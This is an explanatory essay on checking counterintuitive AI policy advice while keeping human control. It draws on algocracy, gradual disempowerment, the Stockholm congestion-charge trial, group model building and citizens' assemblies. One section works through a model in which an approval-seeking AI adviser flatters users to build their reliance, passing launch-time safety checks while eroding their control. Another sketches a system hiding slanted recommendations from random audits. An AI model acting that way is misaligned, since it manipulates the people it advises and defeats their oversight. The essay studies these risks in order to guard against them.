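People can check surprising advice best when a policy works quickly and its effects are easy to measure. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city's housing office send fewer appointment reminders because people have started ignoring them. The office can send fewer reminders to a random half of its clients for two months and compare attendance between the two halves. Nobody needs to inspect the model or believe its explanation, just as mathematicians could check Fable's map without understanding how Fable found it. The office can also record how often the system's surprising suggestions work, which would be relevant evidence for judging later ones.

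When the effects are measurable but slow to appear, as with residents' incomes thirty years after a program closes, people can check only parts of the case. They can ask recent arrivals whether they came for the housing, see how many employers apply for the land, and run the simulation with other assumptions. They can also ask for forecasts of what should happen along the way. A forecast that unemployment will rise by two points by the third year and fall back by the sixth can be proved wrong in the third year, while "things will get worse before they get better" fits almost any outcome for years. If the advice passes all these tests, the council has a decent reason to take it seriously and try it on a small scale, but nothing close to proof.

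When people disagree about the goal, even a perfect forecast of what clearing a neighborhood would do can't settle whether to clear it. The council can ask the AI system for two recommendations, one that counts everyone's welfare equally and one that counts current residents' welfare double, to see how much the answer depends on that choice. If the recommendations differ, checking the forecast more carefully won't tell the council which to follow.

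## How could following unchecked AI advice reduce human control over government?

A housing office can find out within two months whether an AI system was right about appointment reminders, but finding out whether it is right about closing a housing program would take decades. By then, staff may be used to approving its advice. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, describes how governments can develop this kind of dependence. They adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy. They start with systems that people can understand fairly easily and gradually come to depend on ones that nobody can understand.

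### Rule by algorithm

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms gather and organize the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. This can happen without machines seizing power. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers understand that the general aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

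He thinks the same could happen to public decisions, and argues as follows:

1. Legitimate public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts this from Estlund's requirement that people be able to accept the justification for authority over them. He sets a fairly high standard for understanding. A taxpayer facing an audit should be able to examine the factors used to select them, not just know that the system looks for likely tax evaders. But he also thinks results matter, so benefits could outweigh a lack of understanding.

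For this reason he doubts that people should resist by blocking or dismantling such systems. That would be hard, because the technology is everywhere and often out of sight, and governments would lose its benefits. An understaffed tax agency can catch more evasion with an algorithm, and a carefully designed algorithm might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

He then considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people take part:

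- Human review fails if the reviewers can't understand the system. If only specialists can, citizens end up deferring to the specialists.
- Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking might reduce differences between people, but wouldn't let anyone follow a system that handles billions of pieces of data.
- Recording devices would let citizens watch officials, but wouldn't explain an algorithm's reasoning.
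- Personal AI assistants would leave citizens dependent on whoever builds them, and perhaps on the assistants too. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer.

Danaher thinks some mix of review and enhancement has the best chance, but he isn't optimistic. The personal assistant looks more useful now than it did in 2016. Many of the algorithms he had in mind produced a score without a reason, while a resident today can question a chatbot about a housing plan. That makes participation easier, but a resident who accepts the chatbot's answers without checking them is still relying on an adviser's judgment instead of their own.

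### From easy cases to hard ones

For surprising policy advice, the slide would have five links:

1. Good results on cases people can check build trust in the system.
2. Officials follow its advice on cases nobody can check.
3. Officials and citizens lose the skill and standing to object.
4. Colleagues dismiss the remaining objections as the kind of intuition that the system has already shown to be unreliable.
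5. With fewer objections in the way, officials follow the system on more and more decisions they can't check.

People catch fewer errors when a system has been consistently accurate, which is good evidence that trust grows with a system's record, at least outside government. It is plausible that officials would then trust the system on questions where they can't check its answers, but nobody seems to have tested this. Doing so would be a mistake, because a good record on questions with quick answers is weak evidence about effects thirty years away.

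The evidence on lost skill is weaker than it looks. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models an institution's capacity to challenge AI recommendations:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates everything and never practices keeps 83 percent of its capacity each year, and has about 16 percent left after ten years. But the equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo takes the equation's two rates from research on outsourcing, staff turnover and memory, and plausible changes to them move the point of no return from 8 years to as many as 50. The historical test has a more basic flaw, because Sahoo treats $150 billion of US federal spending on prevention in 2007 as about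 86 percent of all federal spending, which was more than $2.5 trillion. Skills fade without practice, so some loss is likely, but the model can't be used to predict how fast it would happen in a government.

Citizens might also lose skills. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people who let language models form their opinions may become less able to reason independently, though it favors using AI to support public debate.

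Objecting to AI advice takes standing as well as skill. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud, with dual nationality among the signs of risk. In theory, case officers could review each file, but in practice a high-risk label created a presumption of guilt that even innocent families couldn't overcome. The algorithm judged individuals and didn't recommend policies, but the case shows that a formal right to review may do little for the people who need it.

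There is no comparable evidence that officials dismiss objections because an AI system's record has shown intuition to be unreliable. People have defended other models in a similar way, as when Alfeld complained that HUD's experts hadn't studied system dynamics. Niu tells an older story about the danger of objecting, in which the Chinese chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court in the third century BC and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. A modern official would risk only a reputation for being obstructive. But Zhao Gao's claim was plainly false, whereas an AI system's good record would give colleagues an honest reason to discount an objector, so they could silence someone who was right without noticing that they had done anything wrong.

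The claim that more decisions will go unchecked is also conjecture, and scandals work against it. Dutch civil servants may have become more careful after the benefits affair. But a failure can only have this effect if people find out about it. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in AI activity. Niu suspects that such governments deal with failures internally, out of public view. They may also just have fewer failures, and records of public incidents don't show which explanation is right.

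### Politicians who still sign the laws

One might reply that states have always relied on experts whom few people understand. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should improve on if we can, and that algorithms that need large amounts of data may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This answer doesn't show that relying on AI would be worse than the reliance on experts we already tolerate.

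*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Voting matters, but states also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the bureaucracy, and those people can question or refuse orders. An economist in a ministry may be hard to understand, but has to live under the policy and can resign over it. If AI systems do this work, the government loses this source of resistance, which existed without anyone having to design it.

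The best evidence offered for this risk comes from states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. This supports the general idea that dependence on people restrains governments, but it doesn't show how much of that restraint comes from human advisers. Human discretion can also do harm, since officials can obstruct a good policy as easily as a bad one.

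Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which democratic procedures continue but matter less. Politicians formally make decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens find the results increasingly hard to understand or criticize. They can question a human official, but an AI system's decision process may be too complex to review without using more AI. Meanwhile, crime and corruption might fall and public services might improve, so the public may see little to complain about.

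This is a scenario, but there is a historical precedent for someone keeping the final say while losing much of the power. Niu describes how the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power for himself. This left the throne with far more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor could approve the reply or write his own. Writing his own meant working out the problem from the beginning, so the emperor usually approved the draft.

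An official who receives a fluent AI draft must choose between signing it and redoing the work. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in private life. In some conversations, Claude wrote people's emotionally important personal messages in full, and the users seemed to send them word for word. A message to a partner differs from a housing law, but these users had strong reasons to care about the wording and still let Claude choose it.

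Officials can refuse AI advice, but Niu argues that refusing is riskier for them. An official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can point to its record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be wrong, and that a mistake brings three times as much blame after an override. The expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following, so an official who wants to minimize blame will follow advice they think is probably wrong. After a scandal about algorithms, however, following one may be the riskier choice.

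Heavy reliance on AI can be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and it excludes dependence and temporary delegation. By this standard, a city that follows an AI system for ten years but could still hire planners and change course has delegated a lot without being permanently disempowered. If it could no longer find planners able to do the work, it would have a much harder time regaining control.

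### Trusted most where nobody can check

Sahoo suggests that governments delegate decisions partly to look legitimate. A decision by a system with a known goal can seem more objective than the same decision by an administrator using personal judgment. Sahoo describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which people trust the system most in fields too complex for human overseers to verify the results, where that trust is also most dangerous.

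Following unchecked AI advice could reduce human control partly because mistakes damage a system's reputation only when people see them. A system that schedules building inspections will sometimes send an inspector to the wrong address, and residents will complain. Errors in the same system's thirty-year housing forecasts will not be visible for a long time. The system could therefore seem more reliable on housing policy than on scheduling, even if its forecasts are much worse.

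Sahoo offers no survey or experiment to show that people react this way. They might trust a system less when they can't see how it works, and some people reject algorithms even when the algorithms outperform them. The paradox is best treated as a hypothesis, which a government could test by asking people how much they trust the same system on matters they can and can't check.

Sahoo also worries about "legitimacy laundering." A government might let citizens file objections to AI recommendations but have other AI systems review the objections and reject almost all of them. The procedure would make it easier to delegate even more to AI. A high rejection rate doesn't prove this is happening, because most of the objections might be wrong.

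### An adviser that can only talk

An AI system that only gives advice may be less safe than it seems. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) points out that people can ignore the advice in any single exchange, but may not be able to after relying on it for a long time. For example, someone finds that an AI assistant's driving directions are usually right and stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

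Oberman's model of this process runs in rounds and uses these quantities:

- x, the state of whatever the person is working on, such as a city's housing
- m, the adviser's message in a given round
- ε, the adviser's influence, which is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice
- η, how much a message builds reliance
- δ, how quickly reliance fades when the adviser stops building it
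- γ, the adviser's patience, or how much the next round's reward counts compared with this round's

In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their action changes the state x. Influence then changes too:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The factor (1 − ε) is the room left for influence to grow, so each further gain is smaller.

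The results depend on three main assumptions. When people don't follow the advice, they act as if they had never read it. The adviser can recommend anything the person could have done, including carrying on as before, so having more influence never gets in its way. And the adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with influence at a rate α:

approval = approval for the message itself + α × ε

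The last assumption drives the loop. People who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less, so they rate the same answer higher. An adviser that increases their reliance now therefore gets higher ratings in every later round.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Under Oberman's assumptions, increasing the adviser's influence can never raise that guarantee and will often lower it. The loss is at most proportional to the adviser's influence, ε, so the person can't lose much control unless the adviser gains influence first.

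The main result concerns an adviser that can either answer or cultivate. Answering is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. Cultivating, for example by flattering the user, builds reliance but costs an amount c of immediate approval. With a user who doesn't yet rely on it, an adviser that wants as much approval as possible will cultivate only if its patience is greater than:

c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

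If reliance doesn't fade (δ = 0), the best strategy is to cultivate from the start until influence reaches the level below, and then simply answer:

1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

As patience approaches 1, so does this level, and the person ends up following nearly all the advice.

In this example with invented numbers, a housing office decides each month whether to inspect a building before approving it. Without advice, the staff always inspect, but their AI adviser always recommends approving without an inspection. Each message the adviser sends to encourage reliance lowers the approval it receives by 0.1 points and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance. Full reliance would add one point of approval a month. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values approval next month at 90 percent of approval this month.

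| Cultivating messages so far | Share of decisions that follow the advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 21 | 89% |

The first cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises it by 0.1 points in every later month. At the adviser's level of patience, those later gains are worth 0.9 points in total. The adviser stops after 21 messages, when there is so little room left that another would lose more approval than it would gain. By then the office can guarantee inspections in only 11 percent of cases. If the adviser had valued next month's approval less than half as much as this month's, it would not have sent any of these messages.

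A safety check at launch would miss all of this, because on that day the office follows none of the advice. Oberman also considers a rule that no message may shift the person's behavior by more than the adviser's current influence. In the model no message can do so, so every message passes. A message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the staff already planned to do, so checking the recommendation would not detect this. Oberman proves that no limit based only on influence at launch, without regard to how long the relationship lasts, can rule out an almost total loss of control.

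This result doesn't rule out repeated checks. An office could count each year how often it follows the advice and would see the number rise. The office would find it harder to tell whether the number rose because the staff had stopped thinking or because the advice had improved.

Following good advice can also serve people's own goals, and the model allows for this. If the adviser always recommends inspecting, every building gets inspected and the office loses nothing in practice. But if the adviser has 89 percent influence, the office's guarantee is still only 11 percent, because the staff would mostly follow the advice if it changed.

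Nobody has measured these quantities in a real government, so the model shows how people could lose control, not how likely that is. Claude's users tend to give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, which fits the assumption about approval but doesn't show that any system plans months ahead to win it. The result also depends heavily on the length of the relationship. In another of Oberman's examples, cultivating never benefits the system if its influence resets after every 15 rounds, but does if the reset comes after 16. The exact numbers are artificial, but the example shows how a system could behave well in short tests and differently in long use.

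The assumption that people ignore advice they don't follow is also too pessimistic about officials. An official who reads that employers need the program's land might use that advice to form a new plan, such as offering them a different site. The model is too optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill. Oberman says losing skill would add a further loss that resetting the adviser's influence wouldn't repair.

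### A government with many advisers

A government has no single ε. AI can influence decisions through people who never use it themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that junior officials adopt an AI system's recommendation 80 percent of the time, their director accepts 90 percent of what they send up, and the minister accepts 90 percent of what the director sends up. If each accepts or rejects independently, about 65 percent of the system's recommendations become the minister's decisions, even though the director and the minister each reject one proposal in ten.

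Consulting several AI advisers can also protect a government, because one system may expose another's mistakes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate what officials would see if they did this. With 14 independent advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time, but in about 95 percent of cases at least two advisers will be on each side. Disagreement is therefore normal even among good advisers. A close vote is still a reason for caution, because the majority is right only about 85 percent of the time when the advisers split 8 to 6.

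Regular disagreement might prompt officials to think for themselves and so keep Oberman's ε low. But it might also let ministers pick the adviser they already agree with. If departments choose advisers by how satisfied their staff are, competition could favor the systems that make staff rely on them most. Nobody has tested which of these effects is strongest.

Consulting several advisers gives less protection if they share the same errors, as language models often do, because officials can't tell from agreement alone whether an answer is right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If governments buy in a similar way, ten departments using differently named assistants may be relying on just three companies.

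Officials can copy each other too. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that a public record of who agreed with whom may not show whether two advisers made the same error separately or one followed the other. Recording each person's first judgment, and when they saw other people's, would help distinguish the two cases.

The biggest difference from the one-user model is that a government may have no outsider to limit its relationship with the AI. In the model, an outside limit on ε keeps the person's guarantee from falling too far, although it can't reverse the results of earlier advice, such as demolished homes. In a government, the auditors and legislators who would enforce that limit may consult the same systems. Oberman acknowledges this and says his guarantees apply to one relationship, not to society as a whole.

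### Three different harms

Suppose the city follows its AI system's advice and closes the housing program. People could object for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

The advice may have been wrong, leaving residents poorer. This is bad policy, which human experts also cause. If an AI system forecasts better than the city's planners, following its advice will reduce this harm.

Even if the advice is right and residents end up better off by their own standards, they may have had no real say. More accurate forecasts don't fix this, and may make it worse by giving officials more reason to stop asking residents what they want. Many people would accept having less say in exchange for better results, and it isn't foolish to prefer a well-run city to more public meetings. If voters choose to delegate housing policy, understand roughly what they are delegating and can take it back, I see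 little to object to.

The problem is that officials gradually stop checking AI advice, decision by decision, first in easy cases and then in hard ones, without anyone choosing this.

Finally, the advice may serve whoever owns or steers the system, such as the company that trains it, a minister who writes its instructions, or someone who has tampered with it. Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the people behind an algorithm, and answers that giving power to such a group would also be a problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but that both can also lose it at once. A minister who secretly instructs the system to favor closing programs gains power over the council and the voters. If the company changes the system and nobody in the city notices, the minister, the council and the voters all lose power.

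*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on what the systems do and doesn't claim that they are conscious. It is useful where an outcome doesn't trace back to any one person's intention. But if citizens think the AI adviser is in charge, they may forget to ask who trained it and who writes its instructions.

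Someone could hide a few slanted recommendations among the advice of a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a year, four of which favor a particular developer, and the city thoroughly checks 20 at random. The chance that it checks none of those four is about 65 percent. The system could deserve its reputation for accuracy on the other 196 and still give slanted advice on the four decisions that the developer cared about.

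## How can a surprising policy be tested while citizens keep the decision?

A city that can check only a few of its AI system's recommendations should start with the surprising ones that would affect many people. It can check them in at least four ways without giving the decision to the system or its developers.

| Arrangement | What people can check | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
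| Trial followed by a vote | The policy's early effects | Voters | Some effects come late or can't be undone |
| Modeling with the people affected | Assumptions, and what follows from them | The council, as before | People may learn to accept the model instead of testing it |
| Citizens' assembly | How well experts answer their rivals | The council or voters, after a recommendation | Everyone else has to rely on the assembly |
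| Legal duty to give reasons | The stated reasons and evidence | Officials, subject to the courts | Officials can give reasons they didn't act on |

### Stockholm tries a congestion charge

Economists and transport planners had long recommended that Stockholm charge people for driving on crowded roads, but the idea had little public or political support. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) calls it a common misconception that drivers have no choice about driving and won't respond to a small fee. In a survey a few months before the charge began, 84 percent of car owners expected to make as many trips as before. The claim that a fee of one or two euros would noticeably reduce traffic was therefore counterintuitive, though less so than Forrester's claim that cheap housing hurts the poor.

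Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls in the next term. The mayor broke that promise after the national Social Democrats needed the Green Party's support to govern and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of tolls in return. Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win, and politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial.

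Before charging began, the city set a target of cutting traffic into and out of the inner city by 10 to 15 percent, and a standard transport model forecast a 16 percent cut. From January 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the hour, each time they crossed the boundary on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic fell by 20 to 22 percent, depending on the comparison, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent.

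When the trial ended on July 31, traffic rebounded almost to its old level. The charge returned in August 2007, and traffic fell back to its level during the trial. This on-off-on pattern is unusually good evidence, because any other cause would have had to appear, disappear and return on the same dates. It also partly makes up for the fact that a city can't adopt a policy and do without it at the same time.

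Public opinion changed almost as quickly as traffic. The table shows how many people said they would vote for the charge, leaving out those who didn't know.

| Year | Would vote yes | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | Debate about the planned trial |
| 2005 | 34% | Last months before the trial |
| 2006 | 53% | Fourth month of the trial |
| 2007 | 65% | Four months after the charge returned |
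| 2011 | 68% | Charge well established |

In the referendum, 53 percent of valid votes were for keeping the charge. Parties that had opposed it won power in both the city and the country on the same day, but they kept their promise to respect the result. Politicians agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass only after the referendum, so people had voted for the charge without knowing where the money would go.

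Only the city's vote counted. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and a majority of all the votes combined opposed the charge. Eliasson points out that only municipalities with liberal or conservative majorities, where polls already showed opposition, held these extra votes, so the combined total doesn't represent the region either. Still, many people who drove into the city had no vote that counted, and traffic measurements couldn't show whether they should have had one.

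### Why did opinion move?

The obvious explanation for the change in attitudes is that people saw the charge working. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues wrote in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and that this was "pivotal" to the change.

In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), Eliasson later found that this explanation didn't fit the surveys very well. Belief in the charge's benefits rose only a little in 2006 and was back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15 to 53 percent.

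People also failed to notice much of the change in their own behavior. Their reports implied a 5 to 10 percent fall in private car trips across the boundary, but the measured fall was about 30 percent. The transport model had predicted drivers' behavior more accurately than the drivers described it. This is a point in favor of models, but this one dealt with a familiar kind of choice, and its developers had plenty of data about how people respond to travel costs.

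Later research puts more weight on status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement already exists. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) examines Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and concludes that this bias was the main reason attitudes changed. It attributes none of the change to benefits being larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion using data from four cities.

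If they are right, a vote after a trial is a weaker test than it seems. People might also get used to a harmful policy, and officials could call a policy a trial to get it past the opposition. Stockholm had some protection against this because it turned the charge off before the vote. Support was no lower in the referendum than in the April survey, taken while the charge was running, though the survey covered the whole county and the referendum only the city. It is therefore better to judge whether the charge worked from the traffic counts, and to use the vote to judge whether people were willing to live with it.

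### What two pilots would add

In the housing example, a citizen who saw the model's result was 23 percent confident that ending the program would help residents. Suppose the city now runs two pilots, each ending the program in some randomly chosen buildings. It announces in advance that a pilot will count as a success if residents there are better off after two years than residents of similar buildings that kept the program. Each pilot has an 80 percent chance of success if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false.

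A success is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the citizen's odds by four:

- before the pilots: 8 to 27, or 23 percent
- after one success: 32 to 27, or 54 percent
- after two successes: 128 to 27, or 83 percent

If the first pilot fails, the citizen's belief falls to 7 percent. After one success and one failure, it is 23 percent. A second success raises it less if the pilots aren't independent, for example because the same energetic manager runs both.

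The city can run these pilots even if nobody can explain the AI system's recommendation, but it has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose ending the program would raise the average family's income by $2,000 a year if the claim is true and lower it by $2,000 if it is false. If the claim has a 23 percent chance of being true, the average family should expect to lose about $1,090 a year. The expected gain is $170 at 54 percent and $1,300 at 83 percent.

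Declining a policy with a 23 percent chance of helping is sensible, although in 23 of every 100 such cases the city will turn down a policy that would have helped. Declining at 83 percent because nobody can explain the recommendation gives up a large expected gain. After one successful pilot, the city does better to wait for the second than to act immediately. The second pilot has about a 53 percent chance of success, and if the city goes ahead only if it succeeds, the expected gain is about $685 a year per family instead of $170. Waiting two years costs about $340 per family, which the better decision recovers within a year.

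Pilots are much less useful when benefits come late. If the policy would make things worse for the first five years even if it eventually worked, a two-year pilot might succeed 50 percent of the time when the claim is true and 40 percent when it is false. Two successful pilots would then raise the citizen's belief in the claim only from 23 to 32 percent. Stockholm's charge was easy to test because drivers responded on the first day. Even there, a short trial didn't show the full effect, because traffic became more sensitive to the charge over the following years as people found more ways to adapt.

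Some policies also can't be undone. A family that loses its home in a pilot doesn't get its old life back when the pilot ends. Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson add in *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process* that interest groups form around a new policy and make it hard to reverse. Employers who had moved onto the program's land, for example, would fight to stay. The city could make its pilot more reversible by letting current residents stay and keeping vacant homes empty for two years, but that would test a milder policy.

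### Building models with the people affected

When a pilot would take too long, people can still examine the argument for the policy. In group model building, people who work on a problem or are affected by it help build a system dynamics model of it, usually with a facilitator. *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2016) counted at least 45 quantitative studies of the method since 1987. Researchers commonly look for more consensus, better communication and stronger commitment to the conclusions, but a group could achieve all three even if its model is wrong.

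The evidence for even these benefits is mixed. Akkermans and Vennix (1997) examined six projects and confirmed some of the expected benefits, partly confirmed others and rejected the rest. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, by McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, warns that the circumstances of field studies may bias the results. An organization that agrees to spend several days building a model together may already be good at cooperating.

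People are more likely to find mistakes in a small model. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend models with a few stocks and at most seven or eight major feedback loops. Their example is a version of *Urban Dynamics* with three stocks, for housing, business buildings and population. In it, as in Forrester's version, a government jobs program does little lasting good because the jobs attract newcomers.

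The small version also makes it much easier to see which assumptions the theory depends on. The simulated city decays because its modelers assume that housing lasts longer than business buildings and is easier to build once the city is full. Without those two assumptions, the decay disappears, although unemployment still rises. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues say this dependence is almost impossible to see in the full model. A tenants' association could check both assumptions against the city's building records.

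They also defend the small model's accuracy by comparing its output with the populations of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, which grew, leveled off and declined. This is weak support because many theories could produce that pattern, and New York's population had passed its earlier peak by the 2000 census.

Their other example comes from a welfare project that began in 1997 with New York State agencies and three counties. Officials wanted to know what would happen if they spent more on helping families find jobs. In the model, this eventually left more families on welfare. Families found work faster, but they overwhelmed the services that helped people keep their jobs, so more of them returned to welfare.

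A simplified calculation shows how helping families find jobs faster can leave more of them on welfare. The six-month job search comes from the model, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose 100 new families go on welfare each month, finding a job takes six months, and half of those who find one later return. The total stays steady when 200 families find jobs each month, because 100 of them stay off welfare and offset the 100 new families. At any time, 200 × 6 = 1,200 families are on welfare. Now suppose better help cuts the search to five months, but services become crowded and 60 percent of those who find jobs return. Then 250 families must find jobs each month for 100 to stay off welfare, and 250 × 5 = 1,250 are on welfare. If the share returning had stayed at half, the total would have been 1,000.

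The surprising result depends on one relationship, between how crowded the services are and how many families return. The modelers based it on meetings with experts. When they held the share of families who return constant, more help with finding jobs reduced the number of families on welfare, as officials had expected. County records could help settle which version is closer to the truth, and caseworkers would know which records to check even if they had never seen a feedback diagram.

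However, people who can read a small model may still fail to predict what it will do. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, describes giving MIT graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a store each minute. Ninety-four percent could tell when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 42 percent could tell when the store was fullest, which is when the two lines cross. This is better evidence about intuition than Forrester's classroom story, though it concerns a specific mistake that teachers can explain in a few minutes. It suggests that citizens need to run a model themselves, since most people will misjudge its behavior from a diagram.

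### Do people learn to test the model or to accept it?

Anyone can run the climate and energy simulator En-ROADS and read its equations. *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a role-playing game built around it. Players represent groups such as fossil-fuel companies, renewable-energy companies and climate activists. They negotiate policies, the facilitator enters these into the simulator, and everyone sees how much warming would result. Players usually miss the warming target in the first round and try again.

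The researchers surveyed students before and after five sessions. They could match before-and-after answers for about half of the participants, up to 172 for each question. Average worry about climate change rose from 3.06 to 3.27 out of 4, and its personal importance from 3.47 to 3.79 out of 5. Agreement that new technologies will solve the problem fell from 3.60 to 3.40 out of 5. The share who thought people were the main cause of climate change stayed at 72 percent.

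These changes are modest and were measured without a comparison group. One of the researchers works for Climate Interactive, which distributes the simulator. More importantly for citizens who want to keep a decision, the reported survey questions measured what people knew, felt and supported, but not whether they could find a mistake in En-ROADS. The game also sets the goal in advance, and the facilitator keeps asking for new pledges until the simulated warming is low enough. This format is reasonable for teaching climate science, where the main findings are well established, but a city that used it for a disputed housing model would mostly be teaching residents the model's conclusions.

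A better exercise would be to give several groups a housing model with a deliberate error, such as the assumption that newcomers never leave, and count how many groups find it. If few do, residents' approval of the real model is weak evidence that the model is sound.

Sterman, who helped develop the climate game, also warns modelers against using participation to sell their conclusions. He wants them to drop the phrase "getting client buy-in," and complains that they often design tests to prove a model right and to promote their own authority. Like Forrester, he thinks nobody can prove a model correct, so modelers should invite critics to look for flaws with them. He adds that results usually depend more on what a model leaves out than on the exact numbers in it. A tenants' association could therefore double and halve every number in a model and still miss the most important mistake.

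*Insuring the Usefulness of Models in Forecasting Human Needs* (Meadows and Robinson, 1981) similarly advises clients to beware of modelers who are out to prove a point, to ask for a rough model before paying for a large one, and to reject any description they don't understand. In an invented conversation, a client hires a modeler to help sell a policy he already likes. When the model shows that the policy is counterproductive, the client dismisses the result as "garbage in, garbage out."

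Under their rule, a city should refuse an AI recommendation that nobody can explain, but it could first ask the system to build a small model that leads to the same recommendation. If ending the housing program helps in that model only when employers quickly take over the land, residents know which assumption to investigate. If no small model leads to the recommendation, the system may be wrong, or the real reason may be too complicated to simplify. The city can't tell which, so it would have to give up some good policies to avoid the bad ones, though it loses little by doing so when confidence in a recommendation is 23 percent.

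### Citizens' assemblies

Most people don't have time to build a model or question its authors. A citizens' assembly is a smaller group that does the questioning for them. Organizers choose its members by lottery, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. The members hear from and question rival experts, discuss the issue and vote on a recommendation.

People do change their minds in such settings. In 2019, the America in One Room experiment brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Their policy views changed considerably compared with a control group's, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. This doesn't show that their new views were more accurate. A chatbot can also change opinions in nine minutes. An assembly that questions AI systems should therefore hear from at least two with opposing instructions, rather than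 a single system that the organizers chose and prompted.

A narrow majority can arise by chance. If fully informed citizens were evenly split on ending the housing program, an assembly of 100 people chosen at random would still cast at least 53 votes for ending it about three times in ten. A council should therefore treat a 53–47 vote as a tie.

The main objection is that everyone else has to defer to the assembly. Lafont's worry about blind deference applies here because members who have spent months studying a question no longer think like the people they were chosen to represent. A tenant who took no part in the discussion has no particular reason to expect that she would have come to agree with them.

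A referendum returns the decision to the public, who may reject what a citizens' assembly recommends. In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. The next year the system won 57.7 percent in a referendum, short of the 60 percent the government required, and in a second referendum in 2009 it won only 39 percent. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 percent of its members' votes were for allowing it without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. In 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Irish voters could judge abortion by their own values without deferring to anyone. A counterintuitive housing policy is more like a voting system, which is technical and unfamiliar to most people.

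Oregon has used panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters to review ballot measures. Each panel questioned a measure's supporters and opponents, then wrote a short statement of its findings and the best arguments on each side, which the state printed in the official voters' pamphlet. This method requires less deference because voters could ignore the panel's opinion and still use the facts it had found.

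Members of an assembly can hear about an AI system's record, listen to experts who think its unexplained recommendation is wrong, and still have no way to tell who is right. They are much better placed to decide what risk is acceptable, including whether to allow a pilot, how much to compensate families if it fails, and what result should end it. They could also decide that a 23 percent chance of helping doesn't justify putting anyone's home at risk. Because that decision could mean losing a good policy, some of the residents it might have helped should have a chance to argue with the members first.

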